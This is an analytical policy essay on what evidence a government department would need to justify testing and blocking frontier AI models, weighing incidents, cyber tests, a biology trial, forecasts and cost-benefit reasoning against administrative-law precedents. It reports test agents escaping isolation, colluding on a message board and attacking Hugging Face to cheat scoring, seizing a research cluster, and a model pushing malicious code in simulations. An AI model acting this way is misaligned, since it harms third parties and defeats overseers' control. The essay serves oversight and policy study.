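
1. Some frontier models can cause harm on that scale, or help someone else cause it.
2. They might actually do so, despite their safeguards and other people's defenses.
3. Testing models and blocking some of them would reduce the danger.

As of December 2026, the evidence that AI systems have dangerous abilities is strongest for cyberattacks and much weaker for biological weapons. Very little evidence bears directly on the third claim.

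### The Hugging Face break-in

The lawyers would probably start with an incident from July 2026, because a real event is harder to dismiss than a forecast. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Each running copy of a model, called an agent, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

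OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

A developer would point out that the agents ran under reduced safeguards and did not come close to killing 50 people. The department could cite *Sierra Club v. DOT*, where two derailments that hurt nobody were enough to show that the risk of a third was not speculative, although that case concerned a duty to study a danger rather than a power to restrict it. The department could also show that the break-in was not unique. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

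A more serious difficulty is that a power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model and the break-in happened during the kind of testing the rule would require. The department would have to extend the rule to models that developers use only internally, or cite the break-in only as evidence of how agents can behave. Otherwise it would repeat the Consumer Product Safety Commission's mistake with pool slides, where the danger was real but the Commission could not show that its warning signs would work.

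The investigation had limits too. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week, and agreed to let the company redact nonpublic information. It left much of the reading to AI agents it described as "often-unreliable". These limits matter less because OpenAI, which had good reason to downplay the incident, reported the same central facts. But both accounts rely on OpenAI's records, so they are not fully independent.

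### What the cyber tests measure

Capability tests give the department numbers that other laboratories can try to reproduce. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

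| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The small number of runs is not a serious weakness, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75 percent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

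It is harder to say how far the result applies to real networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most corporate ones, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. A developer would compare the test to the gas model that EPA applied to MDI, a chemical that does not behave like a gas.

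The department can reasonably defend testing models without safeguards, because such a test measures the ability that the safeguards have to contain and shows what a thief who stole the model could do. But it would then need separate evidence that safeguards can fail or that thieves could steal a model. It has no comparable defense for testing without a security team, so it should claim only that these models can defeat a hardened network that nobody is actively defending. The institute calls its results a floor, not a ceiling, but that describes the models' general abilities and does not show that they could defeat an actively defended network.

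The record should also include less alarming results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top tier. If the department left out the top-tier result, a court could find that it had ignored contrary evidence.

None of these tests measures deaths or damage, so the department would still have to explain how a break-in could lead to a disaster, for instance by showing what happens when a hospital or power company loses control of its systems. Records of past attacks by people would help.

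### Developers' own reports

Some of the most useful evidence comes from the companies that the rule would restrict, because a company that wants to sell a model has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous it is. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws during a single evaluation.

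The developer would answer that "Critical" is a private label for an ability and does not measure the likelihood of harm. It would add that "cannot rule out" resembles OSHA's carcinogen policy in Benzene, which treated benzene as unsafe at any level until someone proved otherwise. The department could avoid this argument by relying on the test results rather than the label.

The department would also have to address the reassuring parts of the same reports. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The department could test that claim itself, but it could not quote the reports' warnings and leave out the safeguards they describe.

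If regulators use companies' candid reports to justify bans, companies could become less candid in later reports. EPA had a similar incentive to be less candid after it lost the chloroform case, because it lost for having praised the scientific evidence against its own default assumption. Penalties for misleading reports would help, but a company can still choose not to look for evidence of risk.

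### The trial with 153 novices

The best-designed study in the record is the least helpful to the department. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters off.

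Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial cannot rule out that AI helps novices make weapons, though a developer would cite it as proof that AI does not. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

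Given those answers, the trial does not prove that the models are safe, but it is not evidence of danger either. It also weakens the department's other evidence on biology, because models that outperformed experts on written tests gave novices little help in the laboratory. The department would do better to leave biological weapons out of its first rule, or to commission a larger trial with current models and people who have some training. Under *Prometheus*, agencies need not normally conduct their own studies, but an agency whose best study found no significant effect would need to explain thoroughly why it was regulating anyway.

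### Forecasts and the argument from bottlenecks

No one can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so any estimate depends on expert judgment. Forecasters have erred in both directions. Before the biology trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others would complete the core tasks, and they were wrong about both the completion rates and the gap between them. On cyberattacks, by contrast, the AI Security Institute expected its new network to hold out much longer than it did, and Thesis9 reports that it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao predicted a set of hard problems would resist AI for several years, but a model soon solved over 25 percent of them.

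Experts also disagree about how AI would change society. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent, superintelligent actors. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress.

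The department would have to answer the newest version of this argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on the models' abilities. They favor many kinds of defense, but they consider resilience the most neglected and want it to become central. A developer could use this to argue that the government should help people repair software and secure laboratories before it holds back useful models.

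The argument works well for biology, where the novices' difficulties illustrate a bottleneck well. It works less well for cyberattacks, because an attacker does not have to reorganize a company or retrain its staff. At Hugging Face, the agents went from finding leaked credentials to controlling multiple server clusters in about two days. The department could also argue that blocking a model for a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule out such measures, but if the department ignored resilience when writing the rule, it would have overlooked an important aspect of the problem.

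The department would also need to explain why it was acting now. Kolt and colleagues argue that early action on poor information can work better than late action on good information, just as closing a border helps most before an epidemic has spread. Their argument is strong for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. But it could apply to many fast-moving technologies, so the department would still need evidence that AI in particular is dangerous.

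### A break-even example

Suppose the rule costs $5 billion a year, mostly because of delayed releases, and would fully prevent a $1 trillion disaster. These figures are invented.

$5 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.5 percent

The rule's benefits match or exceed its costs if the chance of the disaster without it is at least 0.5 percent a year. That threshold is 1 percent if the rule would prevent only half the risk, and 5 percent if it would prevent only a tenth.

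Blocking a model is unlikely to prevent all of the risk, partly because other developers catch up. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models with downloadable weights trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. It has since measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If a comparable model becomes freely available six months after the department blocks one, the block prevents at most about half of that year's risk.

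The size of the disaster matters just as much. An incident that causes $1 billion in damage would meet the law's definition of catastrophe, but the rule would have to prevent five such incidents a year to cover its cost. Meeting that definition therefore does not show that the rule is worthwhile.

Now suppose half the experts put the annual chance at 0.1 percent and the other half at 2 percent. If the rule fully prevents the disaster, it is worth $1 billion a year on the first estimate and $20 billion on the second. Whether the combined estimate supports the rule would depend on the averaging method. The ordinary average, 1.05 percent, supports it, but the geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes use when estimates differ by large multiples, is about 0.45 percent and does not.

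To defend its choice, the department would have to explain several things:

- Whether the experts were estimating the same event over the same period. A 5 percent chance over ten years is only about 0.5 percent a year.
- Whether their estimates already assume that developers' safeguards work.
- Why it gave more weight to some experts than to others, and what their earlier forecasts got right.
- How much of the risk the rule would remove, and what evidence supports that figure.

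The department might also choose the higher estimate because it thinks a missed catastrophe would be worse than an unnecessary delay. That is a policy judgment, and the department should say so and point to the words in the statute that allow it. It would also have to be consistent. The SEC lost its shareholder-nomination rule partly because it assumed many contests when it counted benefits and few when it counted costs.

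### Why misuse and loss of control need separate findings

A model can cause harm through misuse, when a person directs it to do harm, or through loss of control, when it does something harmful that nobody asked for. A single total for both risks might not be enough to support the department's rule. OSHA lost its 428 exposure limits partly because a total for the whole rule could not support each limit.

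GPT-5.6 Sol shows why one test cannot cover both dangers. It failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so a rule based on that test alone would have let it through. But OpenAI reports that Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, where they reproduced an exploit and copied private data into a public dataset.

For misuse, the department needs evidence of what the model can do, how much it adds to what people can already do, and how often its safeguards fail. For loss of control, it needs evidence of what the model does without instructions and whether its developer would notice. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that in one relevant test by the AI Security Institute, the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. To use that result, the department would have to show that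 the instructions had not invited the attacks.

The remedies differ as well. Checking who may use a model can reduce misuse but does nothing about an agent that escapes during internal testing. Separate findings would also help if the department lost on one, because the court could leave the rest of the rule in place.

### Secret data and old data

Under *Portland Cement*, the department would have to disclose the crucial evidence behind its rule. Some of that evidence would be sensitive. Publishing a working attack could help criminals, and publishing the test questions could spoil the test, because later models might train on them. Because of this concern about training, OpenAI built a new benchmark from more recent software flaws.

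Other evidence belongs to the companies. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it, so the department would need legal power to examine it.

The safest approach is to base the general rule on evidence that anyone can criticize. The department could publish each test's design, scores and known errors, and ask an outside laboratory to repeat the tests. It could use confidential data only in decisions about particular models, where the developer's experts could see them under a court's protective order.

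Evidence about AI also becomes outdated quickly. EPA needed three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in its soot standard (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models broke into it the first time the institute tested them.

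Older tests usually understate what current models can do, which helps the department. But safeguards also improve, so a developer can argue that the same tests overstate the danger. If the department added crucial new results after the comment period, it would probably have to let people comment again.

The department could reduce the problem by making two kinds of finding. In the rule, it would find that some frontier models have dangerous abilities and set out how to test for them. Before blocking a model, it would then make a fresh finding about that model using current results. This need not be slow. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model the following week.

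### Narrower rules and a duty to report

A developer would also argue that the department did not need to block the model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and limited a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it monitors. Because developers already restrict access this way, a court would expect the department to consider restricted access as an alternative, just as the Supreme Court expected NHTSA to consider airbags. The department could reply that a company may loosen voluntary limits at any time and that such limits do not protect against theft. Its position would be stronger if the rule allowed a complete block only when restricted access would not reduce the risk enough.

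A duty to report tests and incidents would be easier to justify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, tries to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk and giving public officials ways to check.

| | Duty to report | Power to block a model |
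|---|---|---|
| What the department must show | A plausible danger, and useful information that it lacks | That a particular model poses the risk the statute describes |
| Best evidence now | The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's delay in recognizing it | Zero Energy, combined with proof that safeguards fail and that an attack would do great damage |
| Break-even for a $1 trillion loss | 0.005 percentage points a year, if reporting costs $50 million | 0.5 percentage points a year, if blocking costs $5 billion |
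| Main weakness | It prevents harm only if someone acts on the reports | It also delays the model's benefits |

The evidence for a reporting duty is unusually direct. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company says one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was. The public did not learn of OpenAI's role until July 21.

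To avoid the SEC's mistake with the buyback rule, the Commerce Department should say that it wants the reports in order to learn how common such incidents are. It would need to know both how many agents each company runs and how many misbehave. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 1,200 used the message board. Comparable figures from other companies would show whether that proportion was typical.
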